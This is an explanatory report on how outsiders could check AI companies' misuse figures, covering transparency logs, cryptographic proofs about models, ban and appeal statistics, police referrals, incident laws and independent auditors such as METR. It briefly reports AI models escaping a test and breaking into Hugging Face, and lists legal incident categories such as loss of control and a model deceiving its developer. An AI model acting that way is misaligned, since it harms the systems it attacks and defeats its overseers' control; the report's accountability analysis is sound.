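A stronger remedy is to make an order useless until it is in the log. Secure websites already work this way. Each has a digital certificate that ties the site's name to its encryption key, and a browser checks the certificate before connecting. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and used its keys to create hundreds of false ones. In response, engineers at Google started Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. A company that issues certificates sends a draft of each one to several logs, and every log returns a signed promise to add it, usually within 24 hours. Chrome and Safari reject a certificate with fewer than two of these promises. By the project's own count, the logs have taken in more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013.

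The rule holds because browsers both rely on the certificate and enforce the rule. *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* describes a week in which 16 issuers mishandled a switch to new logs and produced certificates that some or all major browsers refused.

Public logs help expose false certificates only if someone checks them. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), an issuer called Fina created 12 certificates for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare runs logs and alerts its own customers to false certificates, but it learned of these only when outsiders reported them in September 2025. It found no sign that anyone had misused them. Cloudflare called the discovery "a lucky one". Most of the software that connects to that address doesn't require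 a log entry, so Fina's certificates would have worked even if Fina had kept them out of the logs.

Google (2026) is testing certificates that an issuer can't create without adding them to a public log. Ordinary certificates back them up for now, and Google plans to invite log operators to take part in early 2027, according to SecurityWeek.

*Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes a similar rule for private data. Several trustees each hold part of a decryption key and use their parts only after checking that the request is in the log. If company C stored its records this way, it could not answer the eleventh order until somebody had logged it. People could still get around the log by reading the data before it was encrypted, much as FBI staff looked at telephone company employees' screens. This would be a particular problem for AI companies,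 because a chatbot has to process a message in readable form to answer it.

Software that is supposed to record every decision can also fail to do so. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a program that decides whether an AI agent may take an action, such as issuing a refund, and must log each decision before returning it. Shaw crashed, froze and disconnected parts of the system during 155,946 requests, and the log contained every decision the program returned. When Shaw let the program answer slightly before the log entry was safely on disk, crashes erased the entries for seven decisions. The log still passed its integrity check, because removing the newest entries leaves the older ones intact.

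The rule slowed the program to about 58 decisions a second for a single customer on Shaw's laptop. That is still about five million a day, more than the roughly 1.4 million moderation actions a day that TikTok reported in late 2025. The log also contained decisions that arrived too late or never reached the agent, so an entry did not prove that the agent had acted.

Shaw's program keeps its own log. A related tool in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) also keeps its own log and has no outside witnesses. A company could rebuild such a log from the beginning unless outsiders hold copies of the log's fingerprints.

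### Proofs about AI models

Most recent cryptographic research on AI concerns the model itself. A customer can't tell whether a provider has substituted a smaller model, and a regulator can't tell whether the model that passed a safety test is the one the public uses. In principle, a company could commit to its model and then prove that this model produced a given answer, without revealing its weights.

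These proofs have been slow because they must account for every intermediate number in the calculation and use arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for. *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take 18 days, assuming a separate 803-second proof for each token (a piece of a word). Newer systems prove a whole answer at once. The fastest in a survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, is from a company called Attestable and proves 53 tokens a second for a model more than twice as large. At that speed, a 2,000-token answer would take less than 40 seconds to prove.

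Xia and colleagues warn that the reported costs come from different hardware and security settings, so the proof times below are only a rough guide:

| System | What it proves or attests | Model size (parameters) | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | The committed model processed a text of 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds on one graphics chip |
| DeepProve | The committed model wrote a whole answer | 270 million | One minute for every 86 tokens |
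| Attestable | The committed model wrote an answer | 31 billion | One second for every 53 tokens, on one graphics chip |
| VeriLoRA | The company carried out one step of extra training as declared | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times the step itself |
| zkLLMPoT | The committed model's score on an auditor's texts | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens |
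| Attestable Audits | The score of a model tested inside secure hardware | 8 billion, compressed | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens |

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) requires the company to commit to its model before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the company can't train the model to do well on them. This order avoids one problem of the EU's hate-speech rounds, in which the platforms knew roughly when the tests would take place. The auditor also decides what to measure, which could be how often the model refuses harmful requests.

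*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster but less certain check, in which the company seals a record of the model's internal calculations and opens only a small part of it. Sealing took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with seven billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The check depends partly on the assumption that different models leave distinguishable traces.

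With secure hardware, a protected area of a chip runs a program that even the machine's owner can't see into or change, and the chip signs a statement of which program it ran. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that loads a company's encrypted model and an auditor's encrypted questions into such an area. The system runs the test there and publishes the score in a log, with fingerprints of both. Users can later check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint as the one tested.

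The summary of the work puts the cost at 21.7 times that of running the model on a graphics chip, but its own prices, $5.80 against $0.12, imply about 48 times. The lower figure compares ordinary processors with graphics chips and leaves out the secure hardware. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure graphics chips to reduce the overhead to about five times. Everyone involved must also trust Amazon, which makes the hardware.

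### Bans, appeals and referrals

Proving which model wrote an answer doesn't show how many accounts a company banned. The closest existing system for proving such a count is probably the one in Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*. Inside secure hardware, a language model analyses records of how people use AI. The hardware releases only anonymous totals, and outsiders can inspect the software. An AI company could count misuse in the same way. The guarantee would cover how the hardware processed the records, but not whether the company had supplied all of them.

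Bans could follow the "no entry, no effect" rule instead. The company's software would have to post a sealed entry before it could disable an account, and would give the user a receipt. Banned users could then monitor the log as website owners do. If 1% of them checked, the chance that at least one person noticed an omission would be 95% if the company left out 300 bans, but only 26% if it left out 30. These figures are probably too optimistic, because someone banned for planning violence is unlikely to complain in public. Receipts also wouldn't reveal invented bans, which a company might add to look vigilant. An auditor would have to open a random sample of entries to find those.

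Appeals suit a log better, since the user knows that an appeal exists and wants an answer. The police could post their own entry when they receive a referral, and outsiders could compare the two counts. The hardest case is a decision not to refer. A company could require its staff to seal their decision and reasons before closing a flagged case. Had OpenAI done this, a court could have ordered it after the Tumbler Ridge shooting to open its entry from June 2025, knowing that nobody had rewritten it since. The log would have held nothing about the attacker's second account, which OpenAI had not yet found.

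The case against investing much in these methods is that falsified records are not the usual problem. For example, FBI staff entered letters late, and Verizon changed how it counted renewals. Amazon could have sealed each of its child-abuse reports and proved the total correct, even though nearly all of them were false alarms. Two companies could prove how many accounts they had banned for "violent content" while defining the term differently. An auditor who reads 300 random files would catch errors like these that even a perfect proof would miss.

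An auditor can't always read the files. American secrecy law barred the Global Network Initiative's assessors from seeing national security demands, and zero-knowledge proofs were designed for that situation. Anyone who writes such a proof also has to define exactly what it counts. For bans and appeals, where an auditor could read the records, cryptographic commitments alone would provide much of the assurance at almost no cost. An AI company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its enforcement log every day and let an auditor choose afterwards which entries to check against it.

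## Which AI misuse figures an outsider could check

An auditor can compare a log with a figure only if the company publishes the figure. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish numbers about the misuse of their chatbots, but not the same ones.

### What the companies publish

OpenAI received 620 government requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Its summary page doesn't give the outcomes. Its detailed reports for earlier half-years do:

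| Kind of request | Requests that produced data, July–December 2024 | Requests that produced data, July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 43 of 57 (75%) | 146 of 224 (65%) |
| Content | 10 of 13 (77%) | 62 of 75 (83%) |
| Emergency | 1 of 1 | 1 of 10 |

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI also disclosed that it had made "over 200" referrals to the police on its own initiative between July and September (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027 and covering the second half of 2026, but it hasn't said which numbers the report will contain.

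Anthropic (2025) opened its Transparency Hub in February 2025 with counts of banned accounts, appeals, overturned bans, child-abuse reports and government requests. The enforcement figures since then are these:

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
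| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Governments send Anthropic far fewer requests for user data than they send OpenAI. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 22 and disclosed some data in response to nine, while OpenAI received 309. Anthropic's latest reported range for national security demands, 0–99, covers 2024.

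Both companies also report under the EU's Digital Services Act. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025, and the company says the official template doesn't always suit a service like Claude. OpenAI's main page has no total for banned accounts and Anthropic's has none for police referrals, so readers can't compare the two companies on either figure.

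Anthropic also publishes threat reports, including one on a cyber-espionage campaign that used AI to run the attacks. These describe how particular attackers worked, which is useful to defenders, but the company picks the cases, so readers can't calculate a rate from them. Google, Meta and Microsoft have published figures on government requests for years, but the figures generally cover the whole company, so readers can't easily tell a warrant for chatbot conversations from one for an email account. xAI's total of child-abuse reports for 2025 became public through a Senate committee.

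### What the law requires

No general American law makes AI companies publish their bans, appeals or referrals. The new state laws on AI safety deal with rarer and graver events. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists the main kinds:

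- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

The company has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. A user who plans a shooting with a chatbot's help would not normally trigger the duty to report.

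In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. SB 53, California's AI safety law, didn't cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Among other changes, it wants the law to make companies monitor their models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (OpenAI, *Pacing our model development*).

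The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers that break the act, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. This rule usually wouldn't cover an invented count of banned accounts, though publishing one might break general laws against deceiving consumers or investors.

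New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply to false statements as well as missing reports. The act was due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading information in reply to a formal request. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities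 when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unsettled how far a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting.

These laws give regulators some incident reports, but they leave most of the published misuse figures to the companies' discretion.

### Government requests

OpenAI requires agencies in all countries to submit their requests through a portal run by Kodex, an outside firm, so Kodex may have its own record of them. If Kodex published the number of requests it passed to OpenAI in the first half of 2026, readers could compare it with OpenAI's figure of 794. Kodex presumably works for OpenAI, so its number would be weaker evidence than a court's, but it would take almost no effort to produce. The two firms would have to count requests the same way. Apple, for example, counts an amended demand as a new request, whereas a portal might log it as part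 of the original.

A company can look less involved with the police without falsifying the number of government requests it reports, because that number depends heavily on what the company leaves out. OpenAI (2026) handles subpoenas from private lawsuits through a separate process, so it doesn't count them as government requests, however many conversations they cover.

The request is also becoming a less informative unit. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes how investigators can ask a company to identify whoever typed a particular prompt, instead of asking about a person they already suspect. Like a cell tower search, this counts as one request however many people's data the company has to search. Companies could solve most of the problem by reporting such searches separately, with the number of accounts searched and the number disclosed.

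Disclosure rates are a poor measure of how hard a company resists demands, since a company that deletes conversations quickly has less to hand over. An auditor who read a random sample of demands could at least separate refusals from cases where the company had nothing to find. The auditor would need clearance to read national security demands.

### Referrals to the police

OpenAI made "over 200" referrals in three months, compared with the 146 content requests it received in the previous six months. The company may now volunteer information about more users than the police ask about with warrants. But OpenAI didn't break the referrals down by country, agency or type of threat, or say how many led to an arrest.

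It did say that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories. One concerned a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI had told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. Rijo notes that the man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, which puts his arrest around 20 June. OpenAI therefore probably made this referral before the reporting quarter began.

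A trend in OpenAI's referrals to police will be hard to interpret because the company has changed its criteria. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that the criteria were now more flexible, so that a user need not mention a target, a weapon and a time. If referrals then doubled, the new criteria could explain the whole increase. A company could also raise the total by sending the police weak cases, or by counting one user twice when it tells two agencies.

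The second record is scattered across police forces. O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, which would make it easy for the RCMP to count what OpenAI sends. Elsewhere, an outsider can file a freedom-of-information request. PSNI's *Generative AI* (2026), a reply from the police in Northern Ireland, reports that a search of their call-handling software for the subject found 48 records. Greater Manchester Police (2026) received a similar request about the chatbot company Character.AI in July. But a keyword search finds any call that mentions AI, including one from a worried parent, and misses referrals that officers described in other words. A standard code for "reported by an AI company" in police systems would make the count far more reliable.

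Publishing referrals could also encourage companies to report too many people. After an attack, a company with few referrals looks negligent and gets no credit for the innocent users it didn't report. A referral can harm someone even without a conviction. The Brazilian farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's questions without ChatGPT's replies. The best protection is for police to publish outcomes alongside the number of referrals, including how many they closed without finding a threat. Amazon's million false alarms would have looked much less impressive if outcomes had been published with them.

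Police records don't include cases that a company considered and decided not to report. In March 2026, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). An independent reviewer could reassess a random sample of the flagged cases and publish the share that should have gone to the police.

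### Banned accounts

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between late 2025 and early 2026, but that doesn't show that misuse rose as much. The total counts the company's own actions, so it also rises when the company installs better software, changes its rules or attracts more users.

The definition of a ban has also changed. In August 2025 Anthropic described its bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may not do with Claude. By January 2026 it had added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries may use the product. Some of the 11.4 million accounts may therefore have been banned only because their owners used Claude from a country where it isn't allowed. The hub doesn't break down bans by reason, so outsiders can't tell how many.

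The number of accounts banned can also be much larger than the number of people banned. If a spammer opens 10,000 accounts and software closes them all, the company can report 10,000 bans. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) says that when OpenAI bans someone, it may ban that person's other accounts too. A company could also lower its count by using a milder penalty. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) says that ChatGPT will soon be able to end a chat with a user who is fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. A paused account might never appear in a count of bans.

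Since each banned user knows about only one ban, an auditor could best check the figure by drawing a random sample from a sealed log. The auditor could confirm that the accounts existed, that the company closed them and that the recorded reason fits. The number of people behind the accounts would remain an estimate, because a careful offender uses different names, cards and devices.

### Wrongful bans

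In the first half of 2025 Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and overturned 1,000 bans. The number of overturned bans equals 2.9% of the number of appeals and 0.14% of all bans, but neither percentage is the rate of wrongful bans.

The 0.14% rate is correct only if all 655,000 users who didn't appeal deserved their bans. The 2.9% rate holds for all bans only if the users who appealed are typical of those who didn't, and it would mean about 20,000 wrongful bans instead of 1,000. The true rate could be lower than 2.9%, because someone who did nothing wrong is more likely to appeal than a spammer with many other accounts. It could also be higher, because innocent users may not know how to appeal or may just switch to another chatbot. The company's own staff decide the appeals, and they could uphold a mistaken ban or restore a rule-breaker's account as a second chance.

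The uncertainty is far larger in the newest figures. With 42,000 bans overturned and an appeal success rate of 10.6%, the same two assumptions give a range of 42,000 to 1.2 million wrongful bans. The higher success rate might mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, or that it became more generous on appeal.

A random re-review avoids the problem because the users don't select themselves. Suppose independent reviewers draw 1,000 of the 690,000 bans at random and judge 30 wrong. The estimated error rate would be 3%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 4%, or between 13,000 and 28,000 wrongful bans. The reviewers should sample each reason for a ban separately. If 99% of bans were for mass-produced spam accounts, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten bans for other reasons, where a mistake matters most to the user.

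Having outsiders review a sample of banned accounts would require strangers to read private conversations. Removing names gives limited protection, because people tell chatbots about their jobs, illnesses and families, and those details can identify them. But OpenAI's trained staff already read the conversations its software flags, and a sample of 1,000 would expose only one in 690 of the banned accounts to another reader. Reviewers could work on the company's premises and take away only their verdicts. That loss of privacy seems acceptable to find out whether tens of thousands of people lost their accounts by mistake, though users might reasonably want the right to opt out. If many did, the sample would no longer be random.

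A company can improve its appeal statistics by making the appeal form hard to find, but this doesn't affect a random re-review. No method can settle borderline cases, such as a violent short story that two careful reviewers read differently, so reviewers should publish how often they disagreed.

### Child-abuse reports

This figure is the easiest to check because NCMEC keeps a second record, but Amazon's retracted reports show that two matching totals can both be misleading. Anthropic's figures can also mislead, though less seriously. They went from 613 in the first half of 2025 to 5,005 in the second half and 15,079 in the first half of 2026, but the first two count pieces of content and the third counts reports. By then Anthropic had also added software that looks for new abuse images as well as known ones, which accounts for 2,018 of the latest reports. The three categories Anthropic lists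 add up to 14,825, leaving 254 reports unexplained.

Ordinary auditors can't look at the images, since possessing them is a crime. NCMEC or the police would have to sample the reports and publish how many contained real abuse material and enough information to act on.

### Time to act

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's main page shows how quickly the company responds to misuse. A company could easily make its response time look short, because it decides when to start and stop counting. It could start when a staff member opens the case instead of when the software flags it, and stop when an automatic reply goes out. For the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, counting only until the ban would have shown a fairly quick response, although the police heard nothing for months.

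Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, offers a better model in its report on government requests, which gives the median number of hours to its first reply and to its substantive response. An AI company could report the median times from flag to human review, from review to ban, and from flag to referral. But medians hide slow cases. If a company handles 51% of complaints in an hour and the rest in a month, its median is one hour. Also reporting the time within which it handled 90% of complaints would reveal the delay.

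People who complain about misuse know when they complained and when the company answered, so outsiders can check reported response times with planted complaints. To check response times for cases the company's own software found, an auditor would need timestamps that staff couldn't alter later. Outsiders often can't establish how long the misuse had gone on before anyone noticed.

### Misuse that the company missed

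No company can directly count the misuse it failed to find. Biologists have the same problem with the fish in a lake, so they estimate the total by *capture-recapture*. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

Suppose an AI company finds 400 cases of fraud committed with its chatbot. Outsiders such as police and security firms independently find 100, and 20 of these are also on the company's list. The company therefore knew about 20% of the outsiders' cases. If it found the same share of all cases, the total is

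400 ÷ 0.20 = 400 × 100 ÷ 20 = 2,000.

Together the two searches found 480 different cases (400 + 100 − 20), so they missed about 1,520. Sampling error alone makes this estimate rough. With 20 matches out of 100, the 95% interval for the share of cases the company found is about 12% to 28%, which puts the total between about 1,400 and 3,300.

The bigger danger is that the two searches aren't independent. Suppose the 2,000 cases are 500 clumsy frauds and 1,500 well-hidden ones. The company finds 350 of the clumsy frauds and 50 of the well-hidden ones, and the outsiders find 80 and 20 respectively. Both searches find clumsy frauds more easily, so about 57 cases will appear on both lists, and the formula gives 400 × 100 ÷ 57, or roughly 700. The company would appear to have caught more than half of the fraud when it had caught a fifth. Making separate estimates for different kinds of fraud reduces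 this error, if somebody can tell the kinds apart.

Outsiders' lists often depend on the companies in a more obvious way. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, is built from news stories such as TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). If journalists learn of many cases from the companies' own threat reports, the overlap will be too large and the estimate of missed misuse too low. A better second list would come from crimes that police discovered in other ways, such as by searching a suspect's laptop. The estimate will be too high if outsiders deliberately look where the company doesn't, or if nobody recognises that a phishing email on one list and an account on the other belong to the same case. Missing ten of the 20 matches this way would double the estimate to 4,000.

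Matching the lists means comparing names or accounts, which raises the privacy problem again. A trusted third party could do the matching, and some cryptographic methods can count the overlap between two lists without revealing the other entries.

Companies may fear that publishing a miss rate would help attackers. That is a good reason to disclose the rate for a particular technique, such as a way of disguising requests for malware, only to a regulator. But a fraudster would learn little from an overall miss rate for fraud, published six months late, except that fraud often works. Misuse that leaves no trace outside the chat, such as advice that someone reads and never acts on, will be missing from any outsider's list, so only planted accounts can test whether the company would notice it.

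### Serious incidents

Incident counts are usually small, so the definition of an incident matters more than the arithmetic. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED, and OpenAI said more than one of its models had taken part. Most people would call this one incident, but it did not count as an incident under California's definition.

Hugging Face, the victim, had its own record of the break-in and disclosed it days before OpenAI said its models were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have left the incident out of an honest list. California's system allows similar cross-checks because members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, according to the copy of the act published by the law firm Sidley. The state could publish how many incidents it first heard about from someone other than the developer. So far, the act provides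 only for an anonymised annual summary and exempts the reports from public-records requests. That secrecy is defensible while a security flaw is unfixed, but less so a year after the company has repaired it.

Some reports go to governments by private arrangement. According to DW, the US government lifted restrictions on two of Anthropic's models in mid-2026 after the company agreed, among other things, to report any malicious activity to the government. The public can't use this second record unless the company or the government publishes a count.

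Incidents inside a company that harm no outsider are the hardest to check. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The developers write these summaries themselves. If staff never recorded an incident, outsiders will probably learn of it only if an employee speaks up.

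### The eight figures compared

The table runs roughly from the easiest figure to check to the hardest.

| Figure | Who else has a record | Check that fits best | What outsiders still can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-abuse reports | NCMEC | Compare totals, then let NCMEC or police sample the files | Abuse the company never detected |
| Government requests | Agencies, courts, perhaps the portal operator | Compare totals and sample the demands | National security demands |
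| Time to act | People who complained | Planted complaints and tamper-proof timestamps | How long misuse lasted before anyone noticed |
| Police referrals | Police forces | Police counts that include outcomes | Dropped cases, unless a reviewer can read them |
| Banned accounts | Each banned user, for one account | Random sample from a sealed log | How many people were behind the accounts |
| Wrongful bans | Each banned user, for one account | Random re-review by independent reviewers | Borderline cases on which reviewers disagree |
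| Serious incidents | Victims and, for some incidents, regulators | Compare the company's list with victims' reports | Unrecorded incidents inside the company |
| Misuse missed | Police, security firms and victims, in part | Capture-recapture and planted accounts | Misuse that leaves no trace outside the chat |

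## Who would audit AI companies and who would pay

Someone has to draw the random sample of banned accounts or reread the cases that staff decided not to refer to the police. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. The best evidence on how much this arrangement matters comes from a field experiment on factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires its more polluting industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their smoke and wastewater every year and report to the state regulator. The plant picks the auditor, negotiates the fee and can hire somebody else next year. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these rules for 233 of 473 plants, which they selected at random, for two years:

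| | Usual system | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Negotiated, often too low to cover proper tests | Fixed in advance, high enough to cover them |
| Repeat checks | Rare | Engineers repeat a random share of the measurements |

In the second year, auditors in the experiment also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

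Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from chimneys. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit. Honest mistakes wouldn't produce that pattern, so it's probable that many auditors made up their numbers.

In the experiment, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the arrangement mattered more than the character of the auditors. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, mostly because the worst polluters cut theirs. The researchers changed several rules together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed.

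An AI company's auditor would also be tempted to please the client, and repeat checks would deter this in a similar way. But bans are harder to check than soot, because two reviewers of the same ban may disagree, while two engineers measuring soot with the same instrument should get nearly the same reading. Gujarat's regulator could also shut a plant down, which gave owners a reason to respond to an honest report, but it is much less clear who would punish an AI company for a misleading count of bans.

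The small number of AI companies is probably the hardest problem. Random assignment works well with hundreds of plants and dozens of auditors, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and few organisations can assess them. An evaluator would soon be assigned to every company again, no matter who made the assignments, and would have a reason to stay on good terms with all of them.

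### Accountants, regulators and researchers

These are the main candidates. Capture means that an auditor comes to serve the organisation it is supposed to check.

| Candidate | Access | Skills | Who usually pays | Who can hold back findings | Main risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | What the law or contract covers | Testing records and controls | The audited company | The company, for confidential passages | They want next year's contract |
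| Government inspectors | Files, by law | Investigation | Taxpayers | Agencies, by classifying material | Political pressure |
| Regulators with power to demand data | Whatever the law lets them demand | Law and policy; they can hire experts | Taxpayers or industry fees | The regulator, under confidentiality rules | Staff who hope to work in the industry |
| Nonprofit evaluators | What the company agrees to | Testing AI models | Donors, sometimes the company | The company, through redactions | Dependence on access |
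| Multi-stakeholder bodies | A selection of cases | Human rights and policy | Members, including companies | The body and its members | Companies help to judge one another |
| Vetted researchers | Data that a regulator approves | Statistics and social science | Universities and grants | The company can contest a request | Reliance on industry grants |

Like Gujarat, the EU's Digital Services Act has the audited company choose and pay its own auditor. To limit the conflict of interest, the Act bars fees that depend on the audit's result, and nobody can audit the same platform for more than ten years. Auditors also can't sell the platform related services in the year before or after an audit. Under these rules, an audit firm can still hope to keep the platform as a client.

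American experience suggests that professional standards and the fear of losing their reputations aren't enough to keep accountants careful unless someone rechecks their work. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which reviews selected audits of listed companies. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the board found that the accountants hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. The board picks riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Listed companies pay for most of these inspections through compulsory fees, but they can't choose the inspectors.

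A regulator can also choose the auditor and make the company pay. Britain's Online Safety Act lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, appoint a "skilled person" to examine an online service at the company's expense. For an AI company that falls under the act, this arrangement would be close to the one in the Gujarat experiment. Ofcom would choose an expert in, say, police referrals, and the company couldn't dismiss the expert for finding too many mistakes.

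A regulator can also demand the figures it wants. Australia's eSafety Commissioner did this with X, and reported in January 2024 that since Elon Musk bought the platform, it had become 20% slower to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75% slower to respond to reports of hateful private messages. X had no reason to volunteer those numbers. They were still self-reported, but a company that lies to a regulator takes a bigger legal risk than one that omits a figure from a voluntary report. The commissioner had earlier fined X for failing to answer some of her questions about child abuse material.

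Inspectors with legal access to files, like those who found the FBI's missing letters, are in the strongest position. But they inspect government agencies, so they could check only the police's record of a referral, not the company's. A multi-stakeholder body such as the Global Network Initiative can examine a company from the inside, though the company chooses its assessor from an approved list and pays the fee. Its main advantage is that companies are willing to join.

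Vetted researchers are better suited to finding patterns than to certifying a total. Under the Digital Services Act, academics who are independent of commercial interests and publish their results for free can apply to national regulators for a large platform's internal data. The platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, but it can't choose the researcher. This route covers a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated the chatbot a very large platform or search engine.

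### METR inside Anthropic

The candidate auditors already working inside AI companies are mostly nonprofits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. A month later, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started work. The team has company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team's members as they would to colleagues.

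Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR can publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Two METR reports from November show what this kind of access can reveal. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed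 that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts. It gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

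The gap between 1.97 and 2 is small, but it mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The company had told the public something more definite than it believed, without anyone falsifying a number, and only someone with both versions could have noticed. An evaluator could similarly compare a published count of bans for misuse with the internal memo behind it.

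Auditors can find some faults with less access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report, using some non-public material, and found that the company had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and too poorly worded to support the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. It still agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence.

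The deeper access came with more secrecy. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. That right was much broader than the categories announced in October, perhaps because the work had started in August. A committee of the British Parliament later asked about the redactions. On 4 December Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused to give the committee the unredacted report, saying the missing material could help other AI developers go faster. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

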